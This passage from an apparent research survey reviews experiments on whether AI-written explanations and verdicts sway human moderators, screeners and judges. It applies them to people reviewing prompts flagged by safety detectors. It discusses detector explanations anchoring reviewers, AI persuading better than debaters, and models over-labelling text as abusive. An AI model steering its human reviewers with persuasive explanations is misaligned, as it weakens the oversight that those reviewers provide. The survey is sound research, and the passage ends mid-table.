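The faster decisions may be as good as the slower ones if the reviewer saves the two minutes because the explanation defines a slang term or identifies the message to look at. But in a long conversation, much of the saving would probably come from reading less of it, and the reviewer would then be relying on the detector's selection of the evidence.

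Users deserve the same treatment for the same behaviour, but policies on abuse are hard to apply. Kath and colleagues cite research in which people agreed only moderately about subtly toxic statements. Reviewers who read the same explanation would probably agree more often, but they would also share its mistakes. The survey cites a study in which models trained on human feedback, including GPT-3.5, tended to label too much text as abusive. Newer models may not do this, but if a detector does, its explanations will push every reviewer to do the same. Experiments with working moderators, such as those at Snapchat, are a better guide to the net effect than either argument.

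Explanations might also keep reviewers from overlooking violations. A reviewer looking for threats may not notice that a chat also breaks a rule on harassment, and an explanation that names the rule would prompt a second look. This is probably the easiest benefit to get without the risks, because the rule's name and text would remind reviewers to check it even without an argument that the user broke it. The reminder would also work after the reviewer had read the chat. RealGuard provides explanations on request, so a company using it could easily withhold them until then, but its reviewers would lose the time they save by not reading the whole conversation.

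## Snapchat moderators shown explanations of reported posts

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the review of flagged prompts. In it, 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judged whether posts broke the company's rules, with and without explanations. All of them had experience with abusive posts, and none was a new hire. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether explanations save time, but they also deliberately included some wrong ones, so the experiment also tests anchoring.

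### Three displays with planted errors

Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three displays:

| Display | What the moderator saw |
|---|---|
| Post only | The text of the post |
| Post and rule | The post and the policy rule it supposedly broke |
| Post and tags | The post, with the relevant phrases marked and labelled |

The rule was a standard paragraph that did not refer to the words of the post, while the tags labelled parts of the post itself. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, they would mark the immigrants as the target and the rest as a dehumanising comparison. No moderator saw the same post twice. The researchers varied the order of the displays and rotated the posts among the displays so that none had easier posts than another.

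In each display, 80% of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations. Another 10% were hateful but had wrong explanations. In one of these, the writer of the post insulted people from Muslim countries, but the tags marked the writer's boyfriend as the target. The last 10% broke no rule, but the explanations presented them as violations. One of these posts quoted an insult against women and answered it with "Shut up". An original tag marked the answer as a rejection of the insult. The researchers removed that tag and kept the one marking the insult.

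Only the verdicts on harmless posts can clearly show anchoring, because trusting the explanation of those posts meant making a mistake. A moderator who trusted a wrong explanation of a hateful post would still reach the right verdict, for the wrong reason.

### Faster decisions and no detectable loss of accuracy

The tags saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the average of 18.14 seconds, while the rule saved no time. Over 7.5 hours of uninterrupted work, the tags would let a moderator judge about 1,610 posts instead of 1,490. With the tags, nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 did not change and three became slower. The three who became slower had all started with the tags, and about half of all the moderators found the posts different from their usual work, so those three may have needed time to adjust.

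Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy on all posts, on the harmless posts or on the hateful posts with wrong explanations. The result for all posts is a weak test, because 90% of them were violations and a moderator who upheld every report would have scored 90%. With no explanation, individual moderators scored between 73% and 92%.

The result on harmless posts is more informative. The 25 moderators each judged 80 of them per display, for a total of 2,000 decisions per display. Suppose moderators wrongly upheld 30% of these posts without an explanation. If the decisions were independent, the experiment could reliably detect a rise of about four percentage points. If the researchers compared only the moderators' average scores, and these had a standard deviation of ten points, it could reliably detect a rise of about eight points. Either way, the experiment would almost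 certainly have detected a jump from 30% to 50%, like the one in the invented queue of flagged prompts, but it could have missed a rise of two or three points.

### Why this counts against strong anchoring

The moderators could have avoided errors by ignoring the explanations, and many of them nearly ignored the rule. In a survey afterwards, only 8% said they had consistently used it, while 80% had looked at it when in doubt and 12% had ignored it. The rule didn't mislead them, but that is weak evidence that it wouldn't mislead moderators who relied on it.

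The tags are a better test because the moderators used them. In the survey, 60% reported using them consistently and another 32% when in doubt, and the moderators worked faster with the tags, which supports these answers. They still did not detectably adopt the planted errors. This is good evidence that reading an explanation along with the material under review doesn't inevitably distort an experienced reviewer's judgement.

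This study is weaker evidence about the explanations that a safeguard model writes. The tags appear inside the post, so a moderator who reads them is already reading the evidence. The moderators stressed that they used the tags as a guide and still read the posts for context, and some criticised inaccurate tags. A reviewer who is given a prose explanation of a long chat can skip much of the evidence.

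The tags also contained no arguments. A tag can misidentify the target of an insult, but it can't contain three plausible reasons why an innocent question is a threat. Apart from the planted errors, the tags came from human annotators. Calabrese and colleagues used human tags because the best automatic system then available scored only about 53 out of 100 on the task, and so many errors would have made it impossible to measure how much correct explanations help.

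Finally, the moderators knew the policy well and judged short posts rather than long, ambiguous conversations. They said their doubts in regular work usually came from slang, unknown symbols and missing cultural context. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding prose explanations to the tags for such cases, which might make moderators more accurate but not faster. Reviewers are also least able to check whether an explanation is correct in these cases.

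### Crowdworkers who read generated prose

Prose explanations did sway people in an earlier experiment. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, recruited 2,400 American crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, to rate 100 tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, explain why each tweet was hateful and also why it was not. One of the two explanations therefore always supported the wrong answer. The average ratings show how far the shorter explanations moved people:

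| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

For the non-hateful tweets, the average rating differed by almost a full point on a five-point scale depending on which explanation people saw. These tweets were evidently hard to judge, since people who saw no explanation rated them slightly above the midpoint. The researchers had deliberately included tweets on which the three original labellers disagreed, and these made up half of the 100.

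The researchers also tested longer explanations that reasoned step by step. When these supported the wrong answer, they did not change ratings significantly (the rating of non-hateful tweets rose by 0.09 and that of hateful tweets fell by 0.15). When they supported the right answer, they moved ratings by more than 0.4. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had to make convoluted arguments for the wrong answer and that readers noticed. If so, readers judged the quality of the argument as well as following its conclusion. Current models can probably argue for a wrong answer more convincingly than GPT-3 could.

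The headline figure, that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets, is less reliable than the average ratings. It comes from comparing the majority verdict of three people who had read an explanation with that of three different people who had not. If 80% of people consider a tweet hateful, two panels of three will reach opposite verdicts about 19% of the time, even when neither has read an explanation. The average ratings are better evidence because they moved in opposite directions depending on which side the explanation took.

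Showing both explanations almost eliminated the shift in average ratings. But the two long explanations together averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end. They might have read only the first explanation, which argued that the tweet was hateful. A company that gives its reviewers both explanations would have to keep them short.

In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people find prejudice that a post only implies. They divided 454 crowdworkers into groups that judged the same 30 posts with different kinds of help. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.5%, but they were always correct, so people could have improved just by following them. Explanations written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, left accuracy at 61.8%.

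Although the average didn't change, the explanations had large effects on some posts. One post joked that a dating site and a family history site are the same website in Alabama, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Of the people who read this explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who read none. On another post, a correct explanation raised the share of correct judgments from 39.7% to 60.2%. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show its typical size. But they show that a model's explanations can help a group of people on some posts and mislead the same group on others without changing the group's overall accuracy.

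Advice can also counteract biases that people already have. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and merchants. Suggestions labelled as coming from an AI reduced most of the biases towards the more powerful party but strengthened a few.

The Snapchat experiment showed tags to professionals, while the others showed prose to crowdworkers, so the difference in results could be due to the people or to the form of the explanations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, hints that both matter. When shown only the AI's label, or the label with highlighted words, tutors followed wrong AI suggestions less often than crowdworkers did. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting, the two groups did not differ significantly. Prose may therefore weaken the protection that expertise provides, though a non-significant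 difference does not prove that the protection disappeared.

### Real tags, random tags and softened words

If people simply followed tags, meaningless ones should make them less accurate. Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, tested this with 100 participants. The researchers call them moderators, but recruited them through Clickworker, a crowdwork site. Some tags marked the intent behind a phrase, such as a threat or an insult. Others marked the group it referred to. For comparison, the researchers also placed tags at random:

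| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per decision | Rated usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |

Random intent tags slowed each decision by about 11 seconds but barely affected accuracy. Participants rated them much less useful than the real tags, so they seem to have noticed something was wrong. They were worse at recognising meaningless confidence scores, rating the AI's certainty at 3.08 with real scores and 3.12 with random ones. Reviewers may also fail to notice when a detector's "high" confidence is meaningless, because they can't check it against the prompt as easily as they can check a tag.

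However, random tags are a mild test because they often fall on irrelevant words and don't consistently favour one verdict, whereas a detector that misreads a prompt will mark the phrases that look most incriminating. If the system mainly tagged hateful posts, the gain from real intent tags may also have arisen because participants treated any tag as a sign that the post was hateful.

HateBuffer, a tool that softens hateful comments to protect moderators, also marks words in ordinary comments to guard against this shortcut. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had moderated an online community. Each participant judged 100 news comments. One group saw the original wording with the target and the offensive words marked. A second group saw a grey box in place of the target, and a third saw milder paraphrases of the offensive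 words. A fourth saw both changes but could click to reveal the original text.

All three groups that saw altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe, at between 3.56 and 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for the original wording. The people who could reveal the original gave an average of 3.58. This fits the idea that seeing a milder version first lowers the later rating, but it doesn't prove it, because people did not always reveal the original. One participant revealed the original wording of an offensive phrase only twice.

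The lower ratings did not lead to significantly different decisions. Participants deleted 62% of the hateful comments when they saw the original wording, and between 54% and 71% in the other groups. But each group had only 20 people, and they varied so much in how many comments they deleted that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. The experiment is good evidence that wording changes how serious a comment seems, but it could have missed a smaller effect on decisions.

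HateBuffer also suggests a drawback to withholding a detector's assessment. One participant wanted to know in advance that a comment was likely to contain violent or offensive language, so that she could prepare herself. A reviewer of disturbing chats may reasonably want the same warning. A company could warn reviewers about the type of material, such as graphic violence, without stating that the user broke a rule.

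### Laypeople who report illegal posts

In a more recent experiment, participants were given written advice in the current style and relied on it much more than the Snapchat moderators did. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose which German law each post broke. One group received no advice. Another received a single suggested law with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance.

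Each person with AI help judged two illegal posts based on the same kind of case. The AI favoured the right law for one and a wrong law for the other:

| Form of help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy fell by about 41 points with a single suggestion and by eight points with arguments on both sides, even though the researchers had given the wrong law the stronger arguments. People were most easily misled when the AI suggested a closely related law, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. When the AI was right, people took a median of 236 seconds with arguments on both sides and 204 seconds with a single suggestion.

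The 41-point fall shows strong reliance, but not necessarily anchoring. Most people don't know the German criminal code, so deferring to an apparently knowledgeable assistant is reasonable. Snapchat's moderators had much less need to defer. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of not seeing a preselected answer, because the balanced version changed both.

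The experiment's relevance to flagged prompts is further limited because all the posts with AI advice were illegal. It shows how people choose between violations, but not whether an explanation makes them see a violation where none exists. Better choices of law also did not lead to milder penalties. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of the people with balanced arguments chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81% of those with a single suggestion, though that difference could be due to chance.

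### The missing experiment on flagged prompts

No published experiment appears to have tested how explanations affect the people who review flagged prompts. Even studies of social media moderation rarely use professional moderators as participants. *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023) compared two styles of explanation for anti-Asian hate speech, but it used crowdworkers instead of moderators and called for follow-up research with real moderators.

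Researchers who build prompt detectors evaluate explanations by other standards. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a detector that marks the words behind its verdict, much like the Snapchat tags. To create training examples, its designers ask a language model two leading questions about each prompt, one assuming it is safe and the other assuming it is unsafe. They keep the marked words only if the model's answers contradict the false assumption and agree with the true one. A human evaluation found that the resulting marks fit people's judgement well, but it did not test whether they help a reviewer reject a false flag. Liu and colleagues likewise assessed RealGuard's explanations without testing what reviewers decided after reading them.

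Some researchers have reviewed flagged chats in an order that resembles LSU. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a collection of conversations with AI companions, a trained annotator first labelled 2,123 chats independently. The annotator then reviewed those labels alongside several language models' predictions and decided the final ones. The aim was to build a dataset, and no comparison group saw the predictions first, so the study can't show whether the order improved the labels.

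Others have tried to write explanations without a verdict. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and each explanation is only an instruction to look for a particular feature of the language. The researchers chose this format partly because stating the verdict could anchor the reader. A detector's explanation could similarly be an instruction to check whether the user names a real person, though the choice of what to check would still hint at the suspected violation.

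The Snapchat design would adapt well to flagged prompts. A company could rotate the same prompts among reviewers who see no explanation, a set of tags or a prose explanation, and plant convincing explanations on harmless prompts. The hard part would be agreeing on which prompts are harmless. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and agreed with the existing labels on only 72.5% of them. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. They were also more likely to overturn a "safe" label on prompts written to disguise their purpose (18.7%, against 7.0% for other prompts). An experiment that relied on the existing labels would count many defensible decisions as errors. It would need independent experts to decide the correct answers, as in the used-car experiment, and enough clear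 cases to distinguish reviewers who were misled from those who disagree.

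## Screeners and lay judges given a verdict with and without reasons

A reviewer who sees a flag knows the detector's verdict even without an explanation. Measuring what the explanation adds therefore requires comparing people who see only the verdict with people who also see the reasons for it. In the used-car experiment, which made this comparison, there was no sign that explanations made people better at spotting bad advice. A field experiment at MIT Solve and an online experiment from the US Army Research Laboratory make the same comparison in more detail.

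### Screening health proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve holds yearly competitions for projects that tackle social problems, with up to $1 million in funding. For its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, 228 people screened 48 real entries and decided whether each one was good enough for the next round. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, randomly varied how much help the screeners got from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model:

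| Condition | Help from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| No AI | None |
| Verdict alone | A recommendation to pass or fail the entry |
| Verdict and explanation | The recommendation and a written rationale |

Each screener worked under two of the three conditions, on randomly selected entries. This makes the comparison between conditions fair, although screeners who had already read some of GPT-4's explanations might have treated its verdicts differently when they later saw them without explanations.

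Solve's rubric has objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, and subjective ones, which call for personal judgement. In the first analysis, screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners with none. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they also saw its rationale. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds or passing it.

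This is plausibly because a screener can check a factual objection against the entry. Lane and colleagues tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who engaged more with GPT-4's factual objections overrode them more often, especially when they were given an explanation. Those who engaged more with its subjective objections agreed with them more often. But the clicks are weak evidence that engagement changed decisions, because someone who already doubts a verdict is more likely to look into it.

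The same distinction applies to flagged prompts. A reviewer can quickly check a claim that the user named a real school, but not a claim that the user sounds serious. OpenAI uses human reviewers partly because a detector may misjudge intent. If the Solve result carries over, a written explanation would also sway those reviewers most when they judge intent.

The effects were similar for the 72 experts and the 156 other screeners. But "expert" here meant anyone affiliated with Solve as an employee, financial sponsor or reviewer, so the comparison provides little evidence about specialists in global health.

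### How the findings changed between versions

The researchers have revised the study at least twice. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions and added a measure of quality based on in-depth expert evaluations. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) and Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article from a technology consultancy, describe a later revision.

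| Version | Effect of GPT-4's help | What the explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More rejections | More agreement with rejections on subjective grounds |
| 2025 | Better decisions, with or without explanations | More agreement, no further improvement and possibly more rejections of promising entries |
| 2026 | Better decisions with the bare verdict | More agreement with rejections, more wrongful rejections and no improvement over unaided screening |

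According to the 2025 version, an organisation that added explanations to its AI's verdicts would still have made better decisions than one without AI, although the researchers warned that it might reject more unconventional entries with high potential. The same organisation would have lost the benefit of using AI according to the 2026 version. All three versions describe the same 228 people and 48 entries, so the change must come from how the researchers analysed the decisions or measured their quality. In the revision, decisions were judged right or wrong against a panel of four experts, but neither Wright nor Okoone explains whether the 2025 version used the same standard.

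The increase in agreement with rejections is better supported, since it appears in every version. Neither version that measured quality found that explanations improved it compared with the verdict alone.

According to Okoone, screeners who did not see GPT-4's verdict reached the same one in 54% of cases. Those who saw it agreed with it in roughly 75% of cases, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Showing screeners the verdict therefore eliminated about 21 of the 46 disagreements per 100 decisions, or nearly half.

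The abstract of the 2025 version warns that explanations increase reliance on AI, then reports that screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations. This widely quoted figure is easy to mistake for the effect of explanations, but it compares people who had AI help with people who didn't, so it mostly measures the effect of the verdict. The conference abstract prints the figure as "19%", which could mean a rise of only about ten points from a base of 54%. A copy of the abstract on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care has "19 percentage points", which fits the later figures much better.

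Explanations raised agreement mainly on subjective rejections, which may have been too few to affect the total much. This could explain why both groups with AI agreed with it about 75% of the time. If subjective rejections made up a quarter of GPT-4's verdicts, a 12-point rise among them would add only three points overall.

Screeners can agree with GPT-4 equally often and still differ in accuracy. If GPT-4 is right about 70 of 100 entries, screeners who agree with it on 75 could make 75 correct decisions or only 65, depending on how many of its errors they accept.

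Wright and Okoone both report that explanations "substantially" increased wrongful rejections of good entries. Neither gives the rate for each condition or an accuracy figure. According to Okoone, screeners given explanations also passed fewer weak entries, which suggests that the explanations made them stricter as well as less discerning. In Wright's quotation, the researchers say that explanations, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification", discourage people from correcting the AI.

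The small number of entries is a reason for caution. If GPT-4 wrongly rejected eight of the 48, all the evidence on wrongful rejections would come from people's reactions to eight explanations, and one or two unusually convincing ones could account for much of the effect. Solving this problem would take more entries rather than more screeners. "Wrongful" also means only that the four experts disagreed with the rejection, because nobody knows which of these projects would have succeeded.

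### Guessing incomes and school results

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, avoided this last difficulty by using questions with known answers. Of the 320 people they recruited online, half guessed whether a person's income was above a certain level, and half guessed whether a secondary school student had passed a class. Each case came with a short table of facts, such as the person's age and education or the student's weekly study time.

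Everyone also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one at Solve. Its predictions were right about 67–69% of the time for the students and 72–76% for the incomes. One group of 80 people saw only the prediction. Three other groups of 80 also read an explanation, written in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

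The researchers had registered their predictions in advance. They expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and answer less accurately. The planned analyses supported only a small part of this:

| Planned analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | No detectable difference between the four groups (p = 0.44) |
| Reliance, neutral explanation | Higher than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03) |
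| Reliance, somewhat persuasive explanation | Higher, but just short of significance (p < 0.09) |
| Reliance, extremely persuasive explanation | No further rise |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | No sign that explanations affected it |

The remaining results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not committed to beforehand. Such results are more likely to be flukes and need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

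In the most important exploratory result, explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. If the exploratory result holds up, the neutral explanations made people more willing to agree without giving them better grounds for it.

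In another exploratory analysis, about 30% of people scored higher than the AI when given the prediction alone, 31% with neutral explanations and 23% with each of the two persuasive kinds. Even when the two persuasive groups are pooled and compared with the other two, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. People also took much longer to decide after reading an extremely persuasive explanation, although the timer started only once the whole text was on the screen.

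### Why accuracy can stay flat while errors rise

Simple arithmetic shows how reliance can rise without much effect on accuracy. Let a be the share of the machine's verdicts that are correct:

change in accuracy = a × (rise in reliance on correct verdicts) − (1 − a) × (rise in reliance on incorrect verdicts)

If 70% of the verdicts are correct and reliance rises by five percentage points on both correct and incorrect verdicts, accuracy improves by two points (3.5 minus 1.5). If reliance rises by three points on correct verdicts and seven on incorrect ones, accuracy doesn't change. Each group in the experiment made about 1,600 decisions, enough to reliably detect a difference in accuracy of four or five points between two groups. The experiment could easily have missed a two-point change in either direction.

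The result would be very different in a queue where most flags are false. In the earlier hypothetical detector for violent threats, only 8% of flags were right. If reviewers' reliance on all flags rose by five points, their accuracy would gain 0.4 points from the correct flags and lose 4.6 from the false ones, a net loss of about four points. Reviewers would probably learn to distrust the flags, which would reduce this loss somewhat. A company can't conclude from the Army experiment that explanations would leave its reviewers' accuracy unchanged, because the effect depends on how often its detector is right.

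In the experiment, the explanations appeared word by word, and participants could answer only when the text was complete. This added roughly six seconds for every 100 words and encouraged people to read text that a busy reviewer might skip, so the explanations may have had more influence than they would in actual review work. But participants also found out after every case whether they had been right. Reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback, and it probably reduced the explanations' influence by helping participants notice that GPT-4o was often wrong.

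The table of facts was short, so the participants also had little to gain by skipping it. The experiment therefore probably underestimates the risk that reviewers will rely on an explanation instead of reading a long chat.

### Neutral wording is not a safeguard

The extremely persuasive explanations included exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. Companies would probably not want their detectors to write this way. The one-sentence rationale in OpenAI's guide to its safeguard model is plain and factual, and plain explanations most clearly raised reliance in the Army experiment. Asking a model for a neutral tone would therefore not be enough to stop its explanations from influencing reviewers.

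All the explanations in the experiment supported GPT-4o's actual prediction. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and others in which explanations that a language model wrote to deceive changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. The comparison with a detector is imperfect, because a false flag is not meant to deceive and its explanation should at least refer to words that are in the prompt. But the result is a reason not to assume that arguments for a wrong conclusion will be easy to recognise, as GPT-3's strained arguments about hateful tweets seem to have been.

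### Would a newer model be more persuasive?

Marusich and colleagues generated their explanations in March 2025, and newer models were available before they finished collecting data. They gave some of these models the same prompts, compared the texts, and concluded that using newer models would probably not change the results much. But comparing texts can't show how people would respond to them, and other research has found that recent models are very good at changing people's minds.

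*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters.

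The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did as well as debaters who had received extra coaching, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims was nearly unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

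The Army experiment fits this account, because plain explanations worked at least as well as exaggerated ones. The AI systems in the debates also used fewer emphatic words than the people did. A detector's explanation that lists six suspicious details in neutral language may therefore persuade a reviewer more than one that emphatically calls the user dangerous.

Even so, the debates don't show that a newer model would have misled more people in the Army experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, so newer models alone can't explain their results. The choice of model matters, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best. But the systems were instructed to persuade people in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a detector writes a single explanation and has no instructions to persuade.

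People in the debates also had no easy way to check a claim about public policy, whereas a reviewer can compare a claim about a prompt with the prompt itself. A reviewer can verify the one or two claims in a single sentence, but a page might contain twenty, and the reviewer would probably check a few and trust the rest. Limiting the length would remove much of AI's advantage over the debaters, but it would not make the text harmless, because the coached debaters still moved opinions by almost ten points with messages of fewer than 60 words.

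Opinions about policy have no right answer, and people can change them without giving anything up. The fourth experiment tested something closer to a decision by inviting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence. The effects of persuasion had mostly faded when researchers followed up months later, but a reviewer decides within minutes of reading an explanation.

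### Teachers who left harsh marks in place

The Solve screeners were most likely to follow the AI when it recommended a rejection. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a related pattern among 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. Half the teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh, and the other half saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient.

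The teachers hardly needed to assess the work, because a list told them which of the student's five answers were correct. They then gave their own mark. The table shows the average distance between that mark and the fair one:

| Suggested mark of 5 was | Fair mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points when the mark was harsh. This made the error 22% larger than with a colleague's label, though the increase is small on a ten-point scale. With lenient marks, the label had no detectable effect. The estimate for lenient marks alone is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.30, but when they analyzed all the teachers together, they found a significant difference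 between the harsh and lenient cases.

The table also shows that, whoever the suggested mark came from, teachers ended up closer to the fair mark when the suggestion was too harsh than when it was too lenient. They were therefore not generally inclined to accept negative verdicts. One reason may be that many teachers dislike giving a 2. One teacher asked how to mark a girl who would be "married off at 12" if the school held her back. The experiment shows only that people correct a harsh mark less when they think it came from a machine.

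Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent. Their evidence is not very convincing, because teachers answered the questions about competence after choosing a mark, so the answers may be justifications for it. Goulas and colleagues also describe those answers inconsistently. They report that teachers considered the human grader more able in both the harsh and the lenient cases, but then attribute the effect of harsh marks to the AI's higher perceived ability.

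The experiment did not include explanations. It also had no group of teachers who marked the work without a suggestion, so it can't show how much the suggested mark anchored the teachers who saw one. Some may have moved away from the fair mark for other reasons, such as giving credit for effort. But the errors are striking because the teachers had the correct answers in front of them, while a reviewer interpreting an ambiguous chat does not.

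Some evidence suggests that explanations can be a problem for professionals too. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested both primary care doctors and laypeople. It suggests that adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation may do more harm than good in some situations. The Snapchat moderators showed no detectable loss of accuracy, which is evidence that explanations don't always do harm.

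### Does a flag work like a rejection?

Upholding a user's flag for breaking a rule resembles failing a proposal or leaving a harsh mark in place, because in each case a person accepts a machine's negative judgement of someone who is not there to reply. Faults are also easy to find, since almost any ambitious health project has a weakness that GPT-4 could describe, and almost any question about medicine doses contains a phrase that sounds alarming out of context.

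Agreeing is often the safer choice for the person deciding, too. A screener who fails a good proposal will probably never find out. A reviewer who upholds a false flag may at worst face an appeal, but one who dismisses a real threat may later learn that someone has died. According to Okoone, the Solve researchers partly attribute their result to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. They add that people find a rejection easier to justify when they are uncertain, and a written explanation gives them a justification.

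Reviewing flagged prompts differs from screening proposals in two ways. Upholding a flag can close an account or lead to a call to the police, while rejecting a proposal changes nothing, so reviewers may want stronger evidence than screeners do. GPT-4 also recommended passing some proposals, which may have made its rejections look considered. A reviewer sees only accusations and, after dismissing hundreds of them, might give the next one little weight. None of these experiments tested a machine that always gave the same verdict.

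Okoone reports that the Solve researchers see a use for explanations in fraud detection and compliance screening, where an organisation may prefer to be cautious. The same argument could apply to violent threats if upholding a flag only led a second person, who had not read the explanation, to look at the chat more closely. The argument is much weaker if the first reviewer's decision alone can close the user's account.

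## Having reviewers judge before they see the explanation

At MIT Solve and in the Army experiment, people who received a machine's verdict saw it before they decided. A company could instead leave the verdict out, or show it only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Leaving it out seems to keep people's standards of evidence fairly steady, while showing it afterwards has had mixed results.

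### Help without a recommendation

In the word-theme experiment that linked recommendations to a lower criterion, Benk and Miller also gave one group help without ever telling them the AI's answer. These people explored the evidence and its uncertainty for themselves, in what the researchers call a hypothesis-driven design. The other designs all included a recommendation:

| Help from the AI | Criterion compared with no help |
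|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 lower |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | 0.21 lower |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | 0.09 lower (could be chance) |

Tools for exploring alternatives did not undo the effect of a recommendation, which suggests that the recommendation itself was the cause.

The advantage over a bare recommendation is less certain than the advantage over an explanation. Each figure has a standard error of 0.06, so by a rough calculation, the gap of 0.10 between the first and last rows could be due to chance, but the gap of 0.25 between the second and last rows very probably is not.

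Knowledge of the task made no difference to the criterion, so Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. However, all the participants were laypeople, and the "experts" were those with more relevant knowledge. The finding is a reason to suspect that professional reviewers are susceptible too, but the study didn't test any.

The hypothesis-driven design was also slow and brought no detectable gain in accuracy. People using it averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. If the same ratio held in a review queue, someone who now reads 90 chats a day would read about 54.

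### Radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis first

Delaying the AI's answer is a compromise, since the reviewer still gets to use it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of every finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw its output from the start. The other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

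| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
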